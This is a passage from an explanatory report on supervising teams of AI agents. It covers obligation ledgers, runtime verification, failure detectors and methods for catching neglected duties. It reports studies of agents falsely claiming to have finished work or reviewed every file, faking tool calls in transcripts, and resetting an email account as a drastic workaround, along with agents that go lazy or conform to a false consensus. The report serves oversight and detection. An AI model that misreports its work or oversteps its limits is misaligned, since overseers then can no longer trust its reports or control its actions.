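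Separating "submitted" from "accepted" is useful here because the tester's message at 13:50 would appear in G, but the test could not become accepted in Q without a certificate. But the list has no equivalent of "violated", and iCORE counts steps without progress instead of checking a clock. A team with real deadlines would have to add both a "violated" status and a clock check.

iCORE scores the state on two properties. The first is work soundness, the weighted share of obligations for which every relevant claim traces back to recorded actions and valid evidence:

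snd(X) = Σ w_q J(q) / Σ w_q

Here w_q is the weight of obligation q, fixed in advance, and J(q) is 1 if every claim about q has that support and 0 otherwise. The sums cover unfinished obligations that the task still needs and finished ones that still affect a decision.

Assignment stability is the weighted share of obligations that no other available agent would handle much better:

astab(X) = Σ w_q S(q) / Σ w_q

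S(q) is 1 if max_m v(m, q) − v(a(q), q) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise. Here, v(m, q) is the value, from 0 to 1, of giving q to agent m, a(q) is the agent that has q, and ε is a small tolerance. The values can reflect measured success, speed or cost, but not an agent's unsupported claims about itself. For finished work, iCORE uses only what was known when the work was assigned, so a bad outcome alone does not make the choice of agent a bad one.

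The overall quality score is the average of soundness and stability. Suppose the supervisor marks the test as accepted at 13:50 on the tester's word alone. If the four obligations have equal weight and the other three have proper support, soundness is 3/4. Suppose this tester's value from past runs is 0.60 and another available tester's is 0.90. The difference of 0.30 exceeds a tolerance of 0.05, so stability is also 3/4, and quality is 0.75.

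### When iCORE intervenes

The active version, iCORE-Audit, recomputes the scores after each step. It intervenes if any of these conditions holds:

- No agent has a productive step available.
- The team has gone a set number of steps without progress.
- There is a defect that needs repair, such as a claim without evidence or work that relied on evidence since withdrawn.
- Another agent would handle an obligation better by more than ε.
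- The quality score is below a set threshold.

iCORE-Audit then sends a diagnosis to an agent that has authority to propose a repair, such as running the missing test or giving the job to someone else. Zhang and colleagues call it the responsible agent, but they mean authority to repair, not blame.

An agent could try to improve the score by deleting difficult obligations from the ledger. In the example, removing the test would raise soundness from 3/4 to 3/3. iCORE-Audit prevents this by freezing the set of affected obligations before it sends the diagnosis, then comparing quality on that set before and after the repair. An obligation that disappears without valid evidence stays in the set and counts as unsound. The system rejects any repair that lowers quality on the set or silently removes an obligation from it.

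### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues tested iCORE on six small, artificial tasks, each with three agents. In one, the agents had to complete four items in order. In another, they had to give maths, search, coding and review work to the most capable agent. The researchers ran 540 controlled episodes, in which a small neural network rather than a language model chose the actions, and planted faults such as removing the evidence for completed work or sending a job to the least capable agent. Another 108 episodes used a language model on three of the tasks.

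The comparison covered six systems, each with 90 controlled and 18 real-model episodes. "Final result" in the table is the weighted share of required work that was correct at the end.

| System | What the monitor sees | Intervenes | Controlled: quality | Controlled: final result | Real model: quality | Real model: final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | Nothing | No | 0.684 | 0.638 | 0.586 | 0.356 |
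| Interaction-only | G | Yes | 0.680 | 0.662 | 0.586 | 0.356 |
| Task-only | Q | Yes | 0.738 | 0.654 | 0.683 | 0.495 |
| Judge | Execution trace | Yes | 0.686 | 0.671 | 0.586 | 0.356 |
| iCORE-Observe | G, Q and Π | No | 0.684 | 0.638 | 0.586 | 0.356 |
| iCORE-Audit | G, Q and Π | Yes | 0.799 | 0.789 | 0.850 | 0.667 |

The paper mainly compares iCORE-Audit with iCORE-Observe, which has access to the same state but never acts on it. Auditing raised quality by 0.115 and the final result by 0.151 in the controlled episodes, and by 0.264 and 0.310 with the real model. But iCORE-Observe is a weak baseline. Its scores are identical to those of the team with no monitor, because even a perfect ledger does not improve the work if nobody acts on it. Its scores are also below the best scores of the monitors that had access to only part of the state, because those monitors could intervene.

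It is fairer to compare iCORE-Audit with the best partial monitor on each measure. iCORE-Audit then leads by about 0.06 in quality and 0.12 in the final result in the controlled episodes, and by about 0.17 on both measures with the real model.

A separate test supports keeping both records. Before giving any feedback, each monitor had to flag unsupported work and poor assignments. The researchers scored the flags with F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. In the controlled episodes, the monitor that was given only the log scored 0.81 on unsupported work and 0 on poor assignments. The monitor that was given only the ledger scored 0 on unsupported work and 1 on poor assignments. Monitors with the full state scored 1 on both, as expected, because the researchers define both defects in terms of that state.

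The real-model results are weak evidence of how capable agents would perform on open-ended work. The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, has only half a billion parameters. It also chose from a list of candidate actions that already contained the task values and templates for the evidence, so it never had to solve the underlying problems.

iCORE's mathematical guarantees are conditional too. If the first state is sound and every update follows the rules, all later states are sound. With further assumptions, quality above one half also gives a minimum for expected performance:

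expected performance ≥ 2(p_min − ε)(quality − ½)

Here p_min is a value that at least one available agent reaches for every obligation. With the experiment's settings of 0.65 and 0.05, a quality of 0.80 guarantees a performance of only 0.36. The bound also requires that performance is a weighted sum over the obligations, the agents' abilities are not overestimated, and the validators are adequate.

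The most worrying assumption is that the validators are reliable. When Zhang and colleagues made them accept wrong results 65% of the time, quality barely changed, from 0.818 to 0.812, but the final result fell from 1.000 to 0.704. Likewise, if the company's validator accepts any file named "test report", the tester's false report will pass and the ledger will look sound.

### Where ledgers fail

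A ledger cannot settle whether an agent met a vague duty. If the supervisor asks for "thorough" testing, the tester can claim success after running almost anything. Singh requires conditions that others can evaluate objectively, and distinguishes a commitment to make the sky green from one to make it appear green to the creditor. The supervisor could confuse the two by recording the tester's duty as "report a pass by 14:00", which a false report would satisfy. Some duties cannot be worded precisely. The supervisor can check that a reviewer opened every changed file, but the reviewer could do so without paying attention to the code.

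Work that nobody assigned has no row. Suppose no agent has the job of withdrawing the patch if it causes trouble. When customers report the fault, every agent can truthfully answer that withdrawal was not its duty. The ownership check in *MechMath Agent Team* would miss this gap because it only finds existing entries that lack an owner. iCORE goes further by letting a run end in success only if accepted work covers every required part of the task. If the company lists "a way to withdraw the patch" as a required part, the gap becomes visible, but someone still has to think of listing it.

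Each row should have one holder, because two agents that share a duty may each leave it to the other. A backup should have a separate row with its own trigger, such as "run the suite if the tester has not started by 13:35".

The problem can also arise during a handover. Suppose the supervisor moves the test to a second tester, the first one stops, and the second one never accepts. The protocol of Nguyen and colleagues numbers each version of an agreement and applies changes only once both sides agree. A supervisor can follow the same principle by keeping the first tester's row active until the second accepts. If both testers then run the suite, the company wastes twenty minutes of computing time, which is much less harmful than an untested release.

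Other duties emerge only during the task. In 44% of the Claw-Eval runs that Nguyen and colleagues analysed, agents discovered only during the work what they needed to delegate, and in another 16.5% they discovered some of it early and some during the work. The researchers had split the tools among the agents, which probably raised these figures, but a ledger written once at 13:00 would still miss duties in many teams.

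Standing rules can create some of the missing rows. Singh calls these rules social policies, and they can create new commitments when a condition holds. For example, the tester's role could include a duty to test every patch the coder delivers. If the coder replaced the patch at 13:55, the ledger would gain a new row with its own deadline, and the earlier test would no longer count as evidence for the release.

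No set of rules will anticipate everything. Suppose the coder sees a warning that the patch will also change customer records, which nobody has planned to test. If the coder does not report the warning, the supervisor has no reason to add a row. A standing duty to report unexpected work would help, because the supervisor could then compare the warning in the coder's action record with the messages the coder sent.

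## Detecting duties that were missed or falsely reported as done

The supervisor can look for neglected duties by searching the log for the evidence that each row of the ledger requires. The timing matters because a search at 17:00 would find the missing test run only after customers had installed the patch.

### The procedure

The supervisor, or ordinary software acting for it, goes through five steps for each row:

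1. **Read the row.** The supervisor notes when the duty is due and what evidence it will accept.
2. **Wait.** The check runs at the deadline, at the trigger, or as soon as the holder claims to have finished, whichever comes first.
3. **Look for the evidence.** The search covers records that the holder cannot edit, such as the test server's log.
4. **Check for an excuse.** The holder may never have received the assignment, may have lacked access or time, or may have reported an obstacle. The supervisor may also have withdrawn the work.
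5. **Classify the case.**

| Class | Evidence of completion | Other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Met | Present by the deadline | None needed |
| Late | Present, but dated after the deadline | An excuse may still apply |
| Blocked | Missing | A valid excuse holds, and the holder did not claim to have finished |
| Falsely reported | Missing | The holder claimed to have finished |
| Neglected | Missing | No excuse holds, and the holder made no claim |

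A falsely reported duty is usually a neglected one too. It has its own class because the false claim may already have triggered later work, which the supervisor then has to stop. A duty can also be falsely reported without being neglected. For example, a tester has an excuse for not running the suite if the test server is down, but it has no excuse for reporting a pass.

A missing log entry suggests that a duty was skipped only if the log was working at the time. If the test server's log wasn't working that afternoon, the supervisor should leave the case open and run the suite again.

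The tester claims to have finished at 13:50, so the check on its duty runs then. The test server's log contains no run on this patch, although the tester had time to do one and reported no obstacle. The supervisor classifies the duty as falsely reported and puts the review on hold. If the supervisor had waited until 14:00, the reviewer might already have approved the patch.

The reviewer's approval triggers the other check. The supervisor searches the file-access log and finds no record of the test report being opened before the approval. The reviewer could have opened the report, so this duty is neglected. If the approval message had also claimed that the reviewer read the report, the duty would be falsely reported as done. Either way, the releaser should not be able to publish until this check has finished.

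### Deadlines and the three verdicts

Whether the supervisor can ever decide if a duty was met depends on how it worded the duty. Runtime verification is the branch of computer science that checks whether a system follows a rule while the system is still running. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) describes the basic difficulty of checking a behaviour that may continue for ever when only its beginning can be observed.

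For this reason, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, use three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. LTL is a formal language for rules about the order of events, and TLTL adds clock times. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) defines a monitor as a function that takes the log so far and returns one of these verdicts:

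- **True** if every possible continuation of the log satisfies the rule.
- **False** if every possible continuation violates the rule.
- **Not yet known** in all other cases.

A verdict of true or false is therefore final. The monitor can never return false for the rule "the tester will eventually run the suite". The tester could still run the suite later, no matter how long it has done nothing, so at least one continuation always satisfies the rule. If the rule is "the tester will run the suite by 14:00", the monitor can return false once 14:00 has passed without a run, because no continuation can then meet the deadline.

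| Duty as worded | When the verdict becomes true | When the verdict becomes false |
|---|---|---|
| The tester will eventually run the suite | When the run finishes | Never |
| The tester will run the suite by 14:00 | When the run finishes | At 14:00, if no run has finished |
| The reviewer will not approve before opening the report | When the reviewer opens the report | If the approval comes first |
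| The releaser will never publish an untested patch | Never, while the system keeps running | At the first such release |
| Every patch will eventually get a test | Never | Never |

The wording in the last row is an easy mistake to make because people naturally phrase standing duties this way. No log can confirm the rule, since another patch may always arrive, or refute it, since an untested patch may still get its test. If the rule adds "within 45 minutes of delivery", the supervisor can detect each missed test.

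A monitor with more information can reach a verdict earlier. The suite takes twenty minutes, so if no run has started by 13:40, none can finish by 14:00. A monitor given the suite's running time could return false just after 13:40, before the tester had filed its report.

The verdict also depends on how quickly entries reach the log. If entries from the test server take up to two minutes to arrive, the supervisor should wait until 14:02 and then judge by when a run finished, not when its entry arrived. In *Monitoring of real-time properties*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart describe how to build monitors for rules with clock times. A verdict of false means that the agent missed the duty, but none of these monitors checks for an excuse, so the supervisor still has to find out why.

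### What silence can show

If a run is missing from the test server's log, that is strong evidence that it didn't happen, because the server logs every run. A missing message from the tester is much weaker evidence, because the tester may have crashed, lost its connection or got stuck on a slow test.

Chandra and Toueg's *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996) addresses networks with no upper limit on delays, where a program cannot reliably tell a crashed process from one that is only "very slow". A failure detector is a program that lists the processes it suspects of having crashed. The paper therefore allows the detector to make mistakes, but specifies what it must get right. Completeness requires the detector to eventually suspect every process that crashes, while accuracy limits its mistaken suspicions of working processes. Both are necessary because a detector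 could be complete by suspecting every process, or accurate by suspecting none, without identifying which ones had crashed.

The usual design relies on heartbeats and timeouts. A heartbeat is a short message that a process sends at regular intervals to show it is still running. Suppose the tester should send one every minute, and the supervisor suspects a crash after two minutes without one. If a heartbeat then arrives after three minutes, the supervisor withdraws the suspicion and lengthens the timeout, perhaps to four minutes. Longer timeouts mean fewer false suspicions but slower detection of real crashes. The supervisor should adjust only the timeout, not the 14:00 deadline. If it also moved the deadline whenever a run was late, it would soon stop detecting late runs.

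Chandra and Toueg also want to limit the damage from mistaken suspicions. If the detector keeps failing, their algorithms may stop making progress but do not produce a wrong result. A supervised team can follow the same principle by letting a suspicion delay the release or start a backup test run, but never remove the requirement for a test.

A heartbeat shows only that an agent is running. The tester could have sent one every minute from 13:15 to 14:00 without starting the suite. Some agent software makes even this limited signal hard to see. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) used OpenClaw, an open-source framework that by default wakes an agent every thirty minutes to go through a checklist. If nothing needs attention, the agent replies "HEARTBEAT_OK" and the software hides the reply. An owner who watches only the chat can't tell this apart from the agent failing to wake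 up. Early in the experiment, scheduled jobs often failed to run, and people had to notice the failures and restart the jobs until a software upgrade fixed the errors.

A count of finished tests from the test server would be more informative than a heartbeat from the tester. iCORE's counter of steps without progress works on a similar principle. If the test count is still zero at 13:40, the supervisor can intervene while a backup tester might still save the release, even if that tester finishes late.

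### Suspected or exposed

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for computer networks that separates suspicion from proof. Each computer, or node, keeps a hash-chained log of its messages and signs statements that commit it to the log's contents. Other nodes, called its witnesses, regularly inspect the log.

PeerReview marks a node as *suspected* if it has not responded to a message, and as *exposed* if a witness has proof that it broke the protocol. In the paper's toy example, each node can lend out 10 units of a resource such as storage. A node that has lent 5 units and then grants a request for 8 more is exposed, because its own log shows that it sent a message no correct node would send. A node that borrows storage and does not return it is only suspected, because the message returning the storage may still be on its way and so there is no proof of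 a violation.

Witnesses send a suspected node a challenge, such as the message it failed to acknowledge. They drop the suspicion if the node answers properly, but exposure is permanent. Under the paper's assumptions, PeerReview never exposes a correct node and never suspects one indefinitely.

If the tester had stayed silent until 13:50, the supervisor could only have suspected a failure. The false report exposed the tester because its signed claim contradicts the test server's log. PeerReview makes no assumption about how quickly messages arrive, so a missing reply is never more than grounds for suspicion. With a 14:00 deadline, however, the supervisor has proof that the tester missed the duty once that time has passed and the test server's complete log contains no run, though the tester may still have an excuse.

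Challenges would be useful in agent teams as well. Before the supervisor records neglect, it can ask the tester for the identifier of its test run and allow a few minutes for a reply. An explanation without an identifier does not answer the challenge, however fluent it is. If the tester ran the suite, the server can confirm the identifier.

PeerReview's method of finding violations transfers less well to AI agents. A witness feeds a node's logged inputs into a trusted copy of the node's software and compares the outputs with those in the log. This works only if the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Agents vary from run to run, so a different output from a second tester would prove nothing about the first. The supervisor can still replay the predictable parts of the job, such as a permission check.

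Replay also cannot confirm facts from outside the system. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Other nodes could detect the error only by checking another source, such as a second station nearby. Similarly, the tester's report has to be checked against the test server.

PeerReview detects a fault only after it has affected a correct node, so Haeberlen and colleagues accept that accountability alone is not enough when a fault does irreversible damage, such as a cash machine paying out money. A company can withdraw a faulty patch but may not be able to undo the damage on customers' machines, so the supervisor needs to check the test before the release.

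### False reports of completion

Shapira and colleagues gave agents email accounts, chat, file storage and the ability to run commands, then invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. One researcher asked an agent named Ash to keep a fictional password secret and later to delete the related email. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting the email account as a "nuclear" option. After the researcher approved this twice, Ash announced "Email account RESET completed". It had disabled its local email client and lost access to its mail, but had not properly verified that the secret was gone. In their overview of the cases, Shapira and colleagues describe agents that reported deleting confidential information while the underlying data remained accessible.

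The experiment shows that agents make such claims in realistic conditions, but not how often, because it was designed to find failures rather than estimate rates. Two other papers from 2026 measure rates.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, studied a failure very close to the reviewer's. They asked agents running on twelve models to review collections of files, for tasks such as a security audit or a decision on whether to release a payments service, and to describe the scope of their reviews. They then compared each report with the agent's tool calls. They counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it had reached the agent, and made sure that every collection fitted into the models' context windows.

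The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unopened files. It admitted that the review was incomplete in only 19.6%. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, and the more capable models within a family did no better.

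Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but they at least told the user that the review was incomplete.

Smyth and colleagues also ran 1,200 trials in which they either required or prohibited delegation to other agents. Requiring delegation increased the share of reviews that covered every file. But when a delegated review was still incomplete, the final report failed to disclose the gap in 83–100% of cases, depending on the model.

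The rates are probably higher than a company would see on easier work. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined them mainly with Claude Opus as the agent. Five scenarios are too few to give a general rate for file reviews, let alone for test runs.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares agents' claims with the state of the system they worked on. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has changed a reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of either. On tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, agents falsely claimed success in 45–48% of their failures on airline and retail tasks. On telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently, they did so in 3% of failures. This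 could mean that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can check, but Advani cautions that telecom was the only area where the customer could do so and may differ in other ways.

The percentage of failed runs reported as successes can overstate how often a supervisor would be wrong to trust a report, because the supervisor does not know in advance which runs failed. Across all three areas, Advani counted 616 false successes and 8,146 real ones, so a supervisor that accepted every apparent success would have been wrong about one time in fourteen. On another benchmark, AppWorld, agents recorded their own success or failure in a database. Of the failed runs Advani analysed there, 75.8% were recorded as successes, but these agents used older models such as GPT-4o.

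Training may be one cause. If the people or programs that score a model's work see only the final report, a confident claim may score higher than an honest admission. Smyth and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI blamed similar scoring for false claims by its earlier model o3. OpenAI responded by rewarding honest admissions on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports for 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

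### Checks that teams skip or do badly

A false report does little harm if another agent checks it properly. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classified failures in 1,642 records from seven multi-agent systems, using a taxonomy they call MAST. Missing or incomplete verification made up 8.2% of the failures, and incorrect verification 9.1%. Stopping too early made up 6.2%, and agents disobeying their roles only 1.5%.

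Neglected duties may be more common than the low figure for disobedience suggests. A tester's role is to check, for example, so skipping its test suite could be counted as missing verification rather than disobedience. The figures also describe failures rather than duties, so they do not give the chance that an agent will neglect a particular job. Most of the systems ran on models from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and current models may show a different pattern of failures.

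Cemri and colleagues found that agents assigned to verify work often checked it only superficially. In one of their experiments, adding a check against the task's overall objective improved task success by 15.6%. A supervisor can choose between three main kinds of check:

| Check | What it can establish about the test | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the system's state | Whether the suite ran on this patch, and with what result | Faults that the suite does not cover | Seconds |
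| Re-run the work | Whether the patch passes the suite now | Whether the tester ever ran the suite | Twenty minutes |
| Ask a second agent to review | Whether the work appears adequate | Confident false claims | One or more model calls |

Inspecting the state is the best check for the tester's duty because it takes little effort and directly concerns what the tester was supposed to do. However, it depends on a record the agent cannot alter. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from the attack showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. A supervisor that relies on a transcript the agent can alter is therefore still partly relying on the agent's own account.

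Re-running the suite gives direct evidence about the patch. It is the right choice if the server's log is missing or the supervisor doubts the log. But a pass at 14:30 would not show that the tester had done its job earlier. Some work is unsafe to repeat. For example, re-running a refund could pay the customer twice.

A second agent can review work that has no simple test, such as whether a code review was careful, but such reviews have performed badly at detecting false completion. Advani asked five language models to judge whether agents had finished their tau2-bench tasks, and measured how well their scores separated false successes from real ones. The measure was AUROC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. No judge exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to take confident language such as "your refund has been processed" as a sign that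 the agent had done the work.

The judges were models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer ones may do better. The judges also had to work from the agents' records and could not query the database. Using a second agent that can inspect the test server would therefore be reasonable, but its findings would depend mostly on the server's log.

More reviewers help only if they fail independently. Under PeerReview's formula for choosing witnesses, in a network of 1,000 nodes where 10% are faulty, six random witnesses per node would keep the chance that any node has only faulty witnesses to about 0.1%. Ruling it out completely would take 100 witnesses per node. The calculation would not apply to six copies of one language model, because they may all be misled by the same confident message.

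None of the three checks reliably detects an agent that meets the letter of its duty with little effort.

### How to act on an alarm

Suppose a company's agents have 1,000 duties in a month and neglect 2% of them, or 20. An automatic detector catches 90% of the neglected duties and raises a false alarm on 5% of those that the agents met:

| | Neglected | Met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 49 | 67 |
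| No alarm | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms (27%) are correct, even though the detector is not especially bad. Met duties so outnumber neglected ones that even a small false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct ones.

When this detector raises an alarm, the supervisor should therefore hold the affected work and make a more reliable check, rather than record dereliction or replace the agent. Acting on the alarms alone would mean wrongly accusing an agent 49 times to catch 18 cases of neglect. The second check is practical because only 67 of the 1,000 duties need it. If every duty were a twenty-minute test run, repeating those 67 would take about 22 hours of computing time, compared with 333 hours for all 1,000.

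A second check with the same error rates would confirm about 16 of the 18 real cases and 2 or 3 of the 49 false ones, so about 87% of the alarms that passed both checks would be correct. This again assumes the two checks fail independently. Checking the test server directly would probably be even better, because it should produce very few false alarms.

Advani's results are close to this example. A simple classifier, trained on the text of past runs, flagged 10% of the tau2-bench runs for human review. It caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were right. False successes made up about 7% of those runs. If they made up 2% and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, only about a fifth of its flags would be right. Flagging 5% of runs instead raised the share of correct flags to 72% but caught only 51% of the false successes, so a team has to decide whether missed false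 successes or wrong flags do more harm. Advani therefore recommends the classifier for choosing which runs to examine, not as an autonomous monitor.

For duties without a cheap automatic check, the supervisor can inspect a random sample thoroughly. Suppose each of the 1,000 duties has a 10% chance of inspection. On average, the supervisor would find 2 of the 20 neglected duties. The chance that all 20 escape inspection is

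0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

or about 12%. Raising the inspection rate to 14% would give the supervisor a 95% chance of finding at least one.

A case found by thorough inspection comes with direct evidence, unlike an alarm from the detector, so the supervisor can act on it at once. The supervisor should also check the same agent's other duties, because each case found in a 10% sample suggests roughly nine more that nobody inspected. Even if the inspection finds nothing, the agents may still have neglected some duties.

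A supervisor that inspects a random 10% of duties has a 90% chance of missing any single neglected one. Random inspection can therefore reveal that an agent often neglects its duties, but it is poor protection for a particular release. The supervisor should check the test server before every release and save random inspection for duties such as careful code review, which take much longer to check.

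## Detecting agents that contribute too little or abandon their role

Suppose the reviewer had opened the test report at 13:52 and approved the patch a minute later with the message "Reviewed, no concerns". The file-access log would show that it opened the report before approving, so the supervisor would mark the duty as met. But the report had no test output attached. Any careful reader would have noticed this, so the review would have added nothing even though it was on time.

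A supervisor can't use deadlines to detect an agent that contributes too little. It has to estimate how much each agent contributed, and when several agents work on the same task, it can't do that from the result alone.

### Why the result does not identify the slacker

The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). In his model, team members share what they produce, and nobody can observe how hard any one of them worked.

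Suppose two agents can each add 10 to the team's output by working, but the effort makes the one working 6 worse off. If both work, the output is 20 and they are 8 better off overall. If the output is only 10, one of them slacked, but the output is the same whichever one it was.

This also makes slacking hard to deter. With an equal split, an agent that works alongside its partner gets 10, or 4 after subtracting 6 for its effort, while one that slacks gets 5 with no effort. No other split solves the problem. To make work worthwhile for both, each agent would have to receive at least 6 less when the output drops from 20 to 10. Their shares would then total at most 20 − 12 = 8, but there is 10 to share out, so at least one of them still gains by slacking.

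Holmström proved more generally that if effort can vary smoothly, no rule for dividing the whole output among the members makes it best for every member to work as hard as the team needs. His solution is to have an outsider keep the output when the team falls short. In the example, an owner could give both agents a reason to work by paying each 10 for an output of 20 and nothing for less. But if one slacked anyway, the other would lose its pay too, and the owner still wouldn't know which of them to blame.

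A deployed language model receives no pay, so the point about incentives matters mainly for training, where developers may reward a whole team for its final answer. The point about information applies directly, because a supervisor that knows only that a faulty patch shipped cannot tell which agent did too little.

### Measuring influence by removing a step

One way to measure an agent's contribution is to remove something it said and see how much the rest of the work changes. Zhang, Li and colleagues did this in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) with ReMA, a two-agent system for solving maths problems. A planning agent breaks the problem into parts and monitors progress, and a reasoning agent does the calculations. The agents take turns and run on the same model with different instructions. Training rewards a correct final answer and gives every turn in a run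 the same credit.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word. To measure a step's influence, the researchers recorded these probabilities for the step that followed, then blocked the model from using the earlier step's text and computed them again. The step's influence is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they move apart. For example, a reviewer's comment would have a lot of influence if it raised the chance that the coder next rewrites a faulty line from 5% to 80%.

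Before ReMA's training, both agents influenced the work substantially. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell towards zero, while the planning agent came to dominate. The reasoning agent often returned blank steps or only copied and summarised the plan. An instruction not to give trivial replies reduced the difference in influence but did not eliminate it.

The effect on accuracy is less clear. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the untrained pair scored 75.0%, the trained pair 74.4%, and the trained pair with the extra instruction 75.6%. The second score is three problems below the first and six below the third. The gap was larger across seven maths benchmarks, where ReMA averaged 52.0% with a model of 7 billion parameters and a single agent trained by a similar method averaged 55.1%, so adding the second agent did not improve accuracy.

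### Why training produced lazy agents

Zhang, Li and colleagues trace the laziness to the training formula, which divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns in the run. Suppose two runs reach the same correct answer, one in two turns and the other in four. Each turn's contribution is divided by two in the short run and by four in the long one. Training therefore reinforces the short run's turns more strongly, unless the long run's turns contribute at least twice as much before the division. Early in training, runs with blank or copied steps were usually shorter, so the formula favored them.

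The paper claims that the formula also favours shorter runs when both runs fail. That seems wrong, because dividing by a smaller number also makes the penalty larger. The explanation is more convincing for successful runs.

Either way, this differs somewhat from Holmström's problem, because neither agent was saving effort for itself, and the two even shared one set of weights. A supervisor that finds a lazy agent should therefore not assume that the agent benefits from its laziness.

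The remedy, called Dr. MAMR, makes three changes to training:

- It removes the division by the number of turns.
- It rewards steps for their influence, averaged over similar steps in other runs so that one unusual continuation does not decide the score.
- It lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. The agent earns a reward if this makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

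The average score rose to 58.4%, above both ReMA and the single agent. On OlympiadBench, one of the harder benchmarks, leaving out the influence reward lowered the score from 52.3% to 45.3%, and keeping the division lowered it to 47.9%. These results all come from maths problems and fairly small Qwen2.5 models. Most companies cannot retrain the models they use, so the most useful finding for them is probably that telling an agent to contribute more helped only a little.

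### Low influence is not proof of laziness

Measuring a reviewer's influence on the coder's next step doesn't distinguish a diligent reviewer that finds nothing wrong from one that writes "no concerns" after a minute. The diligent reviewer might read the full test report and check the patch line by line, but its approval changes nothing in the code. If the supervisor deleted its comments, the coder would carry on just as before.

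Duplicate work causes a similar problem. If two testers find the same fault, removing either report makes no difference because the other still stops the release. Each tester then scores zero, although removing both reports would let the fault through. Shapley values address this by averaging an agent's contribution over different combinations of teammates.

High influence can also be misleading, because influence measures how much an agent changed the work, and the change may well be for the worse. The tester's false "all tests passed" was one of the most influential messages of the afternoon, since the release depended on it.

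A better approach is to judge a reviewer over many patches, including some the supervisor knows to be faulty. A careful reviewer should object to the faulty ones and stay quiet about most of the others. If the reviewer approves every planted fault, its silence on the other patches means very little. Unlike the masking method, this test doesn't require access to the model's internals.

### Do AI agents loaf in groups?

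People often work less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, report something similar in language models. They gave one model a task and told it that up to five named AI models, the "auditors", would check its answer, but the study involved no actual teams.

The task was to find an identifier by linking three facts scattered among 500 tokens of system log entries. Every prompt also contained a wrong identifier, presented as a preliminary guess. The prompt gave no auditor's opinion when there was one auditor, but when there were two or more, it stated that they had unanimously agreed on the wrong identifier. Three models produced 22,500 answers, with background text from three benchmarks: SWE-bench (software bug reports), GAIA (questions for AI assistants) and MultiChallenge (long conversations).

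An answer counted as correct if it contained the right identifier and did not end by adopting the wrong one. The "loafing rate" was the share of answers that adopted the wrong identifier. A model from a different company also scored the written reasoning by how many of the three facts it cited.

The table gives the share of correct answers for some of the combinations:

| Model and background text | No auditors | One, no opinion | Two, agreed on the wrong answer | Five, agreed on the wrong answer |
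|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.4, GAIA | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4, MultiChallenge | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GAIA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single auditor changed accuracy by at most 0.04 in eight of the nine combinations of model and text. If the models were loafing because someone else would check the work, one auditor should have been enough to lower accuracy. Accuracy dropped sharply when the prompt announced a false consensus, and Shehata and Li conclude that the presence of others does not explain the drops.

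The models also seem to have done much of the work. With two auditors on SWE-bench, GPT-5.4's reasoning scored 0.68 out of 1 for citing the facts, but only 23% of its answers were correct. In many cases it apparently found the evidence but still gave the auditors' answer, which is better described as conformity than as loafing.

The exception is GPT-5.4 on MultiChallenge, where a single auditor with no opinion cut accuracy to 0.25. Only 7% of the answers adopted the wrong identifier, so most of the failures just left out the right one. This is the study's closest result to loafing, but it is one combination out of nine. Short reasoning is not good evidence of low effort either, because GPT-5.4 with no auditors on GAIA cited almost none of the facts and still got every answer right.

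The study therefore gives good evidence that some models give in to a false consensus, but little evidence that they work less because others are present. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave in a trivial number of times at most, so not all models have this weakness. A supervisor can reduce the risk by asking each reviewer for a verdict before telling it what anyone else concluded.

### A faulty cook in a team of four

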